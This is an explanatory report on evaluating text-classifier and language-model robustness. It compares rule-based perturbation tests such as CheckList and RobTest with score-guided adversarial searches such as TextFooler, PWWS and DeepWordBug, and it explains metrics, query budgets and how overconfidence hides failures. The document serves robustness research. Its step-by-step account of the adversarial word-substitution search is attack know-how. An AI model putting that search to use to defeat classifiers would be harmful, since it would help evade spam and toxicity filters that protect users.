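# Rule-based and score-based evaluation of text-classifier robustness: what each measures and how they disagree

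## What do "rule-based" and "score-based" mean in robustness evaluation?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of several categories. Examples include spam filters, toxicity detectors for online comments, and sentiment analysis systems, which sort reviews into positive and negative ones. A classifier is robust if its output stays correct when someone rewords the input, misspells it, or alters it in another way that preserves its meaning. Researchers test this by deliberately changing texts and checking how the classifier handles them. They often describe such a test as "rule-based" or "score-based". These terms can refer to how the researchers choose the changed texts or to what they record about the classifier's output, and confusing the two meanings makes a result easy to misread.

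### From a sentence to a label

Take the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy", with which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, illustrate eight kinds of change to a text. A sentiment classifier first computes one raw number for each category, the logit. Suppose the logits are 1.5 for positive and −0.5 for negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

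$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of category $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. In the example, the probabilities are 0.88 for positive and 0.12 for negative. The predicted label is the category with the highest probability, here positive, and that probability is the model's confidence. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest category scores. Here it is 0.76 in probabilities and 2.0 in logits, so a margin is hard to interpret unless its unit is given.

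With only two categories, whoever runs the classifier can set a threshold, the score above which the classifier assigns the positive label. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same label as picking the larger probability. A threshold of 0.9 would label the example review negative, even though the model's scores are unchanged.

Large language models can serve as classifiers in much the same way. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six open models French tasks with two to five possible answers each. They averaged the log-probabilities each model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer, then applied softmax across the answers to get a probability for each. These probabilities determine a label and a margin.

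### What accuracy on unchanged texts leaves out

Misspelling two words gives "I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy." This is a perturbed text, a changed version of an input that should keep its correct label. Suppose the logits move to 0.6 and 0.2, so the positive category's score falls by 0.28 to 0.60. The predicted label stays positive at a threshold of 0.5 but would change at a threshold of 0.7. A change in the predicted label between the original and the perturbed text is called a flip.

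Ordinary test accuracy cannot measure any of this, because a test set normally contains only one wording of each text. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, add that test texts often share the biases of the training texts, so accuracy overstates how well a model will do on other texts. A version of the language model RoBERTa that they trained for sentiment analysis got 94.8% of its standard test sentences right, but failed on 7.4% of airline tweets when they added a random web address or user name. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 20.8% when they swapped one place name for another.

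Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a toolkit for perturbing texts, cites work on large language models by Romanou and colleagues in which a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

Three numbers recur in this literature, and all of them need only labels:

- Flip rate: the share of pairs of original and perturbed texts whose predicted labels differ.
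- Accuracy after perturbation: the share of perturbed texts that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate: among texts that the model first classified correctly, the share for which a perturbed version gets a wrong label.

These measures can differ widely on the same data. For example, a model might classify 90 of 100 reviews correctly. After each review is perturbed once, 8 of those 90 become wrong and 5 of the other 10 become right. Accuracy falls only three points, to 87%, while the flip rate is 13% and the attack success rate is 8.9% (8 of 90). Tran found a similar pattern on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Replacing words with ones that people easily confuse them with left every model's net accuracy almost unchanged but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

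A low flip rate doesn't show that a classifier is useful, because one that labels every text positive never flips. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying ciphers, uses flip rate as its main robustness measure and similarly warns that a method may look robust because it ignores the file's content.

Flip rate also depends on whether one counts trials or inputs when each input has several perturbed versions. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, reports both the share of all trials that flip and the share of inputs with at least one flip. If each text has ten versions and exactly one of the ten flips, the flip rate is 10% by trials and 100% by inputs.

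Labels sometimes change even when the text does not. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) traces such changes to the way a server processes inputs in batches with low-precision arithmetic. The rate of these changes was 30.6% among texts with a margin below 0.01 and 0.18% among those with a margin of 0.25 or more. Some flips that researchers attribute to a typo may therefore be unrelated to it. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models whose outputs vary from run to run, accounts for this with a noise floor, an allowance for variation that occurs even when the text is unchanged.

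### Two meanings of one pair of words

Chen and colleagues define "rule-based" and "score-based" by the information a method uses from the model under test. In their rule-based setting, a program uses no information from the model. It applies rules written in advance, such as swapping two letters, so it makes the same kinds of edit whatever the model is. In their score-based setting, the program can query the model and read its confidence scores. It masks each word in turn, measures how far the confidence drops, and concentrates the edits on the words with the largest drops.

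Other searches use more or less information than this. A gradient-based search, such as the HotFlip-guided word swaps in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), uses the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. Chen and colleagues saw no advantage from gradients in pilot runs and left them out of their experiments. A label-only search uses only the predicted label. The one in *Label Forensics* (2025) makes larger random changes to a sentence when enough variants keep their label, and smaller ones when too few do.

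RobTest, the toolkit in which Chen and colleagues implement their framework, counts correct labels in both rule-based and score-based evaluation. It reports either the share of a text's perturbed versions that the model classifies correctly, averaged over texts, or the share of texts for which the model classifies every tested version correctly. In score-based evaluation, the model's confidence scores help choose the edits but aren't used to calculate the result. RobTest calls this result a "robustness score", which can add to the confusion.

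Readers without this background may well take the terms to describe the result. In that looser sense, a rule-based evaluation sets a rule, such as that the label must not change, and counts the violations, while a score-based evaluation compares the model's scores before and after the perturbation. The misspelled film review passes the rule-based check at a threshold of 0.5, and the score-based evaluation shows a drop of 0.28.

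Real models show the same gap. Yu and colleagues describe an arithmetic question from which they removed accents in two stages. After the first stage, Qwen3-14B, one of the open models in their study, kept the right answer, but its probability for that answer changed. After the second, it switched to a wrong answer. A label check would have missed the change at the first stage. It can also miss large changes. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, the largest change in probability was 0.567, and it occurred among the texts with the widest margins, where no label changed.

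In this report, "rule-based setting" and "score-based setting" refer only to how an evaluation chooses its perturbed texts. A rule-based setting uses fixed rules and no information from the model, while a score-based setting uses a search guided by the model's confidence scores. A label measure is a robustness number calculated only from predicted labels, and a score measure is one calculated from how far the scores move.

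### The four combinations

How a test changes the text and what it measures are separate choices, and researchers have used all four combinations. CheckList (Ribeiro and colleagues) includes invariance tests that apply fixed rules and look at labels. TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), uses confidence scores to guide its search and also reports a count of labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) swaps names by rule and measures how far the scores move. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) uses a search to distort a model's confidence.

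| How the evaluation chooses perturbed texts | Label measure | Score measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based setting | CheckList invariance tests. How often does this kind of edit change the label? | Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis. How far does this kind of edit move the score, and in which direction? |
| Score-based setting | Accuracy under a TextFooler attack. For how many texts does a search fail to find an edit that changes the label? | Calibration attacks. How far can a search move the confidence while the label stays the same? |

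An invariance test needs no correct labels, since it compares two predictions of the same model. Because each test uses one kind of edit, a developer can see which kinds cause failures. Google's service, which did poorly on the place-name test, failed on only 10.2% of tweets when the edit swapped two neighbouring letters. The test cannot rule out that a different typo, in a well-chosen word, would have changed the prediction on nearly every tweet. CheckList belongs in more than one cell of the table because its directional tests use scores. One of them adds a negative phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet and counts a failure if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Google's service failed that test 34.6% of the time.

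TextFooler ranks the words of a text by their effect on the model's confidence, then replaces them with near-synonyms until the label changes or it runs out of candidates. When Jin and colleagues ran it on BERT, then a leading language model, accuracy on short movie reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about 17% of the words changed. If the altered reviews still deserve their original labels, this is strong evidence that damaging rewordings exist for most of the reviews. It is poor evidence about ordinary users, because TextFooler queried the model an average of 166 times per review to find the most harmful wording, and ordinary users don't search this way. The 11.5% figure also doesn't measure how confident BERT was in its wrong answers.

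A score measure is useful when the threshold hasn't been set yet, or when other software uses the score directly. Prabhakaran and colleagues gave a toxicity model the sentence "I hate" followed by different celebrities' names. The model's score was 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. At a threshold of 0.5, all four sentences are labeled toxic, so a label measure shows no difference. At 0.75, only the Timberlake and Perry sentences are. The scores span 0.21 at any threshold, so a score measure can show the problem before a threshold is chosen.

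A drawback of score-based evaluation is that the score can move without any practical consequence. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested a spam filter with 98.75% accuracy on a few spam messages, using a fixed sequence of edits that changed characters, added spaces and appended a friendly closing phrase. The spam probability mostly shifted a little, and no message passed as legitimate. Those shifts don't matter to someone who only wants the spam stopped, at least under these edits. The edits were few and were chosen without using the model's scores, so the experiment doesn't show what a search would have found.

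Calibration attacks change a classifier's confidence while keeping its label fixed, whereas the usual search tries to flip the label. One version shrinks the margin as far as possible, and another raises the confidence. Measures based only on labels therefore show perfect stability. This matters to anyone who acts on the confidence, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

Obadinma and colleagues experimented on images, where an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) applies a related idea to text. It adapts TextFooler's search to lower the confidence that a language model states in its reply, such as "80%", which is useful because many commercial models do not reveal their internal probabilities. The attack does not require the answer to stay the same, and many answers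 changed along with the confidence, so it fits the fourth cell less closely than the image version does.

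## How does a rule-based evaluation produce a robustness score?

In a rule-based evaluation, the evaluator chooses a kind of change, such as typos, and how much of each text to change. A program then writes many perturbed versions of each text without querying the model. The model classifies these versions, and the evaluator counts the correct labels. All of these choices affect the robustness score, and RobTest, the toolkit from Chen and colleagues, makes them explicit.

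### The kind of change

RobTest has eight kinds of change. The table shows what each does to the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

| Kind | What the rule does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats a character | "swet adn" |
| Glyph | Replaces characters with ones that look similar | "ŝmârt" |
| Phonetic | Respells a word so that it sounds much the same | "wotch", "romentic" |
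| Synonym | Replaces a word with a listed synonym | "naughty" for "playful" |
| Contextual | Replaces a word with another that fits the context | "teleplay" for "comedy" |
| Inflection | Changes the grammatical form of a word | "watched", "comedies" |
| Syntax | Rewrites the sentence with a different structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." |
| Distraction | Appends irrelevant text | "True is not False." |

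Some of these rules use external resources. The synonym rule uses WordNet and HowNet, two databases of word meanings, and the contextual rule takes its substitutes from a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The evaluation is still rule-based because the language model only supplies candidate words, and the model under test has no influence on which are chosen.

Chen and colleagues also tag each kind of change by who would plausibly write the resulting text. They tag synonym, contextual, inflection and syntax changes as the work of ordinary users, and distractions as the work of attackers. They give the three character-level kinds both tags, since people misspell words both by accident and to get past a filter.

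### The perturbation degree

The perturbation degree is how much of a text the program changes. RobTest measures it in three ways:

$$D_w = \frac{n_w}{N_w} \qquad D_c = \frac{n_c}{N_c} \qquad D_s = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}')$$

$D_w$ is the number of changed words $n_w$ divided by the total number of words $N_w$. RobTest uses it for all word-level changes and for character-level changes that imitate ordinary users, where it makes only one edit per word. For character-level changes that imitate attackers, it uses $D_c$, the edit distance $n_c$ divided by the number of characters $N_c$. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. RobTest uses $D_s$ for the two sentence-level kinds of change. $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the original and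 the changed sentence. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

These scales are not interchangeable. The example sentence has nine words and 51 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. Turning "sweet and" into "swet adn" changes two words, so $D_w$ is 2/9, or 0.22. The edit distance is 3 (one for the missing letter, two for the swap), so $D_c$ is 3/51, or 0.06. A $D_c$ of 0.22 would allow about eleven character edits in the same sentence, which could make it close to unreadable. A model's scores at degree 0.2 for, say, synonyms and malicious typos therefore can't be compared.

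A smaller problem is that a program can't always change the requested share of words in a short text. Changing one word in a nine-word sentence changes a share of 0.11, so a program asked for a degree of 0.05 must either change nothing or overshoot.

### Writing and classifying the versions

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of the language model RoBERTa, base and large, on three datasets: SST-2 (sentiment in sentences from film reviews), AG's News (topics of news articles) and Jigsaw (abusive online comments). They sampled 1,000 texts from each test set and generated at least 100 versions of each text at each degree, so one kind of change at one degree requires at least 100,000 classifications. All eight kinds at six degrees would require at least 4.8 million for each model and dataset, which is practical for a small model like RoBERTa but takes a lot of computation for a large one.

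The code's documentation, THUNLP's *RobTest* (2023), says the rule-based mode obtains only the model's labels, while the paper says this mode assumes no information from the model. Both descriptions can be correct if the labels are used only to compute the result. A program that used labels to choose the next edit would be running a label-only search, and the code lists a separate "decision" mode.

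Because the model plays no part in writing the texts, an evaluator can write them once and reuse them for every model. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) used another toolkit, *TextFlint*, to apply fixed transformations to 24 existing datasets. They published the 6,903 resulting test sets and ran 95 models on them. TextFlint also includes adversarial attacks, but these need the target model's prediction scores, so an evaluator has to run them again for each model.

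### The average and the worst-case estimate

Once the model has classified every version, there are two common ways to turn the labels into a score. Let there be $N$ texts, where text $i$ has the correct label $y_i$ and $m$ perturbed versions $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{im}$. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gives version $x_{ij}$ the label $y_i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{Worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, c_{ij}$$

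The average estimate is the share of a text's versions that the model gets right, averaged over texts. The worst-case estimate gives a text credit only if the model gets every tested version right. Take three texts with four versions each:

| Text | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Share correct | All correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 1.00 | 1 |
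| B | right | right | wrong | right | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

The average estimate is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67, and the worst-case estimate is 1/3 = 0.33. Fixing the single failure in text B would raise the average to 0.75 and the worst-case estimate to 0.67. Fixing two of the three failures in text C instead would raise the average more, to 0.83, but leave the worst-case estimate at 0.33.

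The worst-case estimate also depends heavily on how many versions of each text the evaluator tries. Suppose a model misclassifies each version with probability 1%, independently of the others. The average estimate is then about 0.99 however many versions there are, but the worst-case estimate is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, with ten versions per text and $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, with a hundred. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of versions. With one version per text, both estimates equal the accuracy after perturbation.

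When Chen and colleagues gave RoBERTa-base film reviews with attacker-style typos at a degree of 0.05, its average estimate changed little but its worst-case estimate fell sharply. They take this to mean that a slightly more persistent attacker will succeed even with tiny edits. They added the average because most kinds of change at high degrees push the worst-case estimate close to zero for any model, which makes models hard to tell apart. However, the average doesn't show how failures are distributed across texts. A value of 0.90 could mean that every text fails in a tenth of its versions, or that a tenth of the texts fail in all of them.

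Neither formula uses the model's prediction on the original text. A review that the model gets wrong before any edit will probably stay wrong afterwards, which lowers both scores. RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base on all eight types of change on SST-2, and Chen and colleagues note that the larger model's better accuracy on ordinary text may explain part of this. For each type of change, RobTest combines the scores at different degrees of change into one weighted score, so the reported number also depends on the choice of weights.

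### CheckList: a pass mark for each kind of behaviour

RobTest produces a profile of scores over increasing amounts of change, whereas CheckList, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, is closer to software testing. A developer lists the behaviours a classifier should have, writes a test for each, and computes a failure rate, the share of test cases that break the expectation. Some tests use simple sentences written from scratch, such as "The food is not poor." The two types that use perturbed texts are invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same, and directional tests, in which it should move a certain way or at least not move the opposite way.

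Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on airline tweets, using three commercial sentiment services as they stood in November 2019 and two research models. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Change to the tweet | Type of test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
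| Change a person's name | Invariance | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add a positive phrase | Directional | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

No model is best on every test. RoBERTa did well on typos and names but failed 13.2% of the negative-phrase cases, while Amazon's service did fairly well on added phrases and badly on web addresses. An average over the rows would hide these differences, which a developer needs to see to fix the model. The team behind Microsoft's service already had extensive tests of its own, but it found many previously unknown bugs in a CheckList session of about five hours.

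The directional rows show that a fixed rule can be a rule about scores, since checking the effect of "You are lame." means comparing the sentiment score before and after the edit. In the code that accompanies the paper, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *CheckList*, express a test of this sort in one line:

`Expect.monotonic(label=1, increasing=False, tolerance=0.1)`

The probability of label 1, the positive category, should not increase by more than the tolerance. A rise from 0.30 to 0.38 passes, but a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 fails, even though it stays below a threshold of 0.5.

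The test counts a failure only when the model's score moves in the wrong direction. A model whose score doesn't change in response to "You are lame." passes, so BERT's 0.0% failure rate doesn't show that the insult moved its score in the right direction.

The invariance tests also have a tolerance, which the paper states only in a footnote. A case fails only if the prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. For BERT and RoBERTa, which predict only two categories, Ribeiro and colleagues treated a positive probability between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. If a typo lowers this probability from 0.70 to 0.62, the label flips from positive to neutral, but the case passes because the probability has moved by only 0.08. A fall from 0.99 to 0.70 also passes, because the label is still positive. The invariance rates in the table therefore leave out flips in which the probability moves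 by 0.1 or less, so the true flip rates are equal or higher.

This tolerance is sensible because a tiny movement across a decision boundary is weak evidence about a model. But someone who reruns the tests on labels alone will get higher failure rates from the same model. The code also lets evaluators easily replace the expectation with any short function of the two predictions and their confidences, and exclude cases to which the test doesn't apply, so two CheckList failure rates are comparable only if they were computed with the same expectations.

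Other directional tests require the label to change. For example, replacing the name in one of two duplicate questions should mean the pair no longer counts as duplicates. BERT failed this test in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. Such tests catch a classifier that gives every input the same label and so never changes its prediction.

### Typing errors and current language models

Evaluators now apply the same procedure to large language models, often with more realistic rules. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a typo generator called MULTYPO for twelve languages. It multiplies the number of words in a text by a chosen typo rate to get the number of typos, then places them one at a time:

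1. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is three times as likely as a one-letter word. It skips numbers, in digits or in words.
2. It picks a position in the word, favouring later letters, where people make more mistakes.
3. It replaces the letter with a neighbouring key, inserts an extra letter, deletes one, or swaps two neighbours. It swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, so "and" can become "adn" but "was" cannot become "wsa".
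4. It halves that word's chance of being picked again, which spreads the typos out.

Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether the edited sentences looked natural. In English, the judges accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences made with the keyboard rules, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a naive generator that made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard. In Arabic, the keyboard rules didn't help (6.0 compared with 6.6).

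They then tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The task closest to ordinary text classification was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' accuracy on XNLI was almost unchanged. Accuracy fell much more on mathematical problems.

The choice of typo rule also mattered. At a 70% typo rate, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's accuracy on XNLI was 43.2% with MULTYPO and 40.7% with the naive generator, both not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On the mathematical problems at the same rate, its accuracy was 38.8% with MULTYPO and 12.0% with the naive generator. Two evaluations of this model on those problems could therefore both report "accuracy with 70% typos" and differ by 27 points.

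Models can also differ widely under one rule. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models on sorting 500 voice-assistant requests into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on the original requests, swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average. Typos lowered it by between 1.3 points (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and 25.9 points (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B).

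Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best accuracy on the original requests, 71.8%, but misspellings lowered it by 11.7 points, to 60.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell by only 1.3 points, from 62.4% to 61.1%. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean text does not predict robustness to typos, and they are right about the size of the drop. But on the misspelled requests the two models differ by only about five requests in 500, so someone who expects a mixture of clean and misspelled requests might still prefer Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

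The typos in this experiment came from a single random draw, so another draw could shift the numbers by an unknown amount. Converting the requests to lower case produced a drop of exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models. This would be surprising if the rule had changed the texts, so the requests may already have been in lower case. Before reporting that models are robust to a change, an evaluator should check how many texts the rule altered.

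The flip rate depends as much on the dataset as on the model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of small decision models, found that typos in 20% of characters flipped 28% of one model's answers on HANS, a test of logical inference between sentences, but at most 3% on descriptions of medical cases. The paper's explanation is that the medical texts contain several clues to the same answer, so some survive the typos, whereas a single word can settle an inference problem. Across models, the flip rate fell from 16.0% at 0.8 billion parameters to 6.0% at 9 billion.

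### What a fixed rule measures and what it misses

A rule-based score estimates how well a model will perform on a stated kind of input. If the rule resembles the way real users type, the score approximates the accuracy those users will get. Because the texts don't depend on the model, evaluators can test every model on the same ones, so a difference in scores reflects the models rather than the difficulty of the texts.

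Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, tested BERT and PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image, on the same film reviews with MULTYPO errors. At a 40% typo rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its original accuracy and PIXEL lost 3.5%. Using identical texts also let them look for a cause. BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and unfamiliar misspellings break into more pieces, which made its inputs 29.8% longer on average. PIXEL's inputs stayed about the same length. This difference is a plausible explanation for BERT's larger loss, but it is not proven because the models also differ in other ways.

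Random edits often miss rare failures. Suppose one in every thousand possible misspellings of a review makes a model change its answer. If RobTest's rule-based setting tries 100 random versions of the review, the chance that it finds no failure is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, in which case the worst-case estimate would count the review as robust. An evaluator would need about 3,000 versions to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. Because the worst-case estimate covers only the versions tried, it can greatly overestimate robustness when the rule picks them at random.

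Missing a rare failure is often acceptable when testing for ordinary typing errors, because a failure that occurs once in a thousand misspellings will affect few users, but not when someone is looking for that failure on purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues state that CheckList cannot be used directly for worst-case security issues. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against attacks, bases the method of an evaluation on its purpose, and estimates worst-case robustness by taking an adversary's perspective. An adversary who can see the model's confidence scores has no reason to choose edits at random.

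## How does a score-based evaluation search for failures, and what can mislead it?

A score-based evaluation uses the model's confidence to choose its edits because there are too many possible edits to test one by one. A text with $W$ words and $T$ possible replacements for each word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ changed versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For a 20-word film review with four replacements per word, that is about 95 trillion.

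### The search, step by step

Most searches of this kind follow the same outline:

1. Query the model on the original text, and continue only if the label is correct.
2. Mask each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label drops. This drop is the word's importance, $I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})$, where $y$ is the correct label and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$.
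3. Take the most important word, try each permitted replacement, and keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most.
4. Go on to the next most important word. Stop when the label flips, the words run out, or the program has used up its query budget, the number of times it may query the model.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "A clever and moving film" a probability of 0.94 for positive. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Masking each word gives:

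| Masked word | Probability of positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| clever | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| and | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| moving | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| film | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The program starts with "moving". The replacement "touching" gives 0.90, "stirring" 0.86 and "affecting" 0.66, so it keeps "affecting". For "clever", "smart" gives 0.70, "ingenious" 0.58 and "crafty" 0.41. Because 0.41 is below 0.5, the label flips to negative and the search stops at "A crafty and affecting film". The search used 12 queries (one for the original, five for the masks and six for the replacements) and changed two of five words, a perturbation degree of 0.40.

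The evaluator repeats this for every text and counts the flips. If the attack success rate is $s$ and the accuracy on the original texts is $a$, the accuracy under attack is $a(1-s)$. Each flip proves a failure, provided the altered text keeps its correct label, but a search that finds no flip is only weak evidence that none exists. In the example, the program settles on "affecting" before it tries any replacement for "clever", so it never tests "A smart and stirring film", even if that edit would also have flipped the label. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain if someone found the worst permitted edit for every text.

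Three searches from 2018 to 2020 became common tests. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). It ranks the words in a text and makes small character edits to the top ones. Ren and colleagues introduced PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). It multiplies the effect of masking a word by the largest drop in the correct label's score that any of its synonyms causes, so a word ranks high only if it matters to the classifier and has a damaging synonym. BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan's *BAE* (2020), takes its replacements from a language model that fills in hidden words.

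The fourth, TextFooler, differs from the outline above in two ways. It deletes words instead of masking them, and if several replacements flip the label, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original. Jin and colleagues allow up to 50 near-synonyms for each word and discard any that are a different part of speech or that, by an automatic measure, change the sentence's meaning too much. TextFooler and BAE are still standard baselines, according to *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text classifiers.

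Ranking the words takes one query per word before the first edit, and *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) proposes a way to reduce that number. How much the ranking helps depends on the replacements available. As a control, Yoo and colleagues changed the words in random order but still used the model's scores to choose each replacement. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, the success rate fell from 92.3% to 72.3% with replacements from HowNet, but only from 55.3% to 53.9% with replacements from WordNet. With WordNet, nearly all of the search's success came from how it chose replacements rather than how it ranked the words.

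### The budget and the permitted edits are part of the result

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how many queries it is allowed. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran TextFooler against BERT on film reviews that average 20 words. The attack succeeded on 13.7% of them with 50 queries per review, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. For a model with 86% accuracy on the original reviews, these rates would mean an accuracy under attack of 74%, 41% and 23%. The low success rate at 50 queries is unsurprising, because ranking the words in a 20-word review takes about 20 queries. That leaves 30 for testing replacements, and a single word can have up to 50 possible replacements.

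Longer texts take more queries to attack. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, which set no query limit, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on short film reviews and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. Allowing the same number of queries for every text will therefore tend to make a model look more robust on long texts than on short ones.

The permitted edits can matter even more. Yoo and colleagues ran the same search on the same Yelp reviews with three sets of permitted replacements, each with its own automatic checks on meaning and part of speech. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of neural network.

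| Source of replacements | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest words in an embedding space | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| HowNet | 92.3 | 95.2 |
| WordNet | 55.3 | 75.8 |

BERT appears fairly robust or hardly robust at all, depending on whether the replacements come from WordNet or HowNet. The gap between the two models also shrinks, from 20.5 points with WordNet to 2.9 with HowNet, because the HowNet edits defeat nearly every text and leave little room for the models to differ. Some of the extra flips with HowNet may come from replacements that change the meaning of the review.

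Changing the search algorithm made less difference. With the embedding-based replacements, the most thorough algorithm in the study raised the success rate against BERT from 33.2% to 47.2%, but used about 20,000 queries per successful attack instead of 187. Yoo and colleagues warn that new search methods are often introduced along with new permitted edits, so a higher success rate may reflect looser rules rather than a better search. TextAttack, a widely used toolkit, keeps the search, the replacements and the constraints as separate components, so an evaluator can change one and hold the others fixed.

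A model can also withstand one family of edits and fail on another. *JevAdvBench* reports that the classic edits, such as synonym swaps and distracting sentences, have little effect on Jev, a recent decision model. So the benchmark instead tests whether an attacker who writes the description Jev bases its decision on can turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

The average number of changed words is easy to misread because evaluators usually compute it only over successful attacks. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, attacked a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5 on questions from Yahoo Answers. Their full method succeeded on 56.5% of the texts and changed 4.4% of the words, while a weakened version succeeded on 27.3% and changed 3.4%. The weakened version changed fewer words because it mostly succeeded on fragile texts, which need few changes, not because it was a subtler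 attack.

### Overconfidence can block the search

The search relies on differences in confidence. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that these differences can almost disappear while every prediction stays the same. They divided each logit $z_k$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature below 1 spreads the logits apart and makes the model more confident, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite. For the romantic comedy review, with its logits of 1.5 and −0.5, the probability of positive is 0.88 at $T = 1$, about 0.999999998 at $T = 0.1$, and 0.505 at $T = 100$. The label never changes because positive has the larger logit at every temperature.

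Raina and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They then made one version extremely overconfident and another extremely underconfident by changing only the temperature, and ran four standard attacks on each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Version of the model | Original texts | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
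|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.96 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident | 88.96 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Underconfident | 88.96 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |

The overconfident version and the unchanged one give the same label to every text, so any edit that changes one model's label also changes the other's. Under TextFooler, the overconfident version still appears three times as robust. The extra 36.5 points come entirely from the search failing to find edits that exist.

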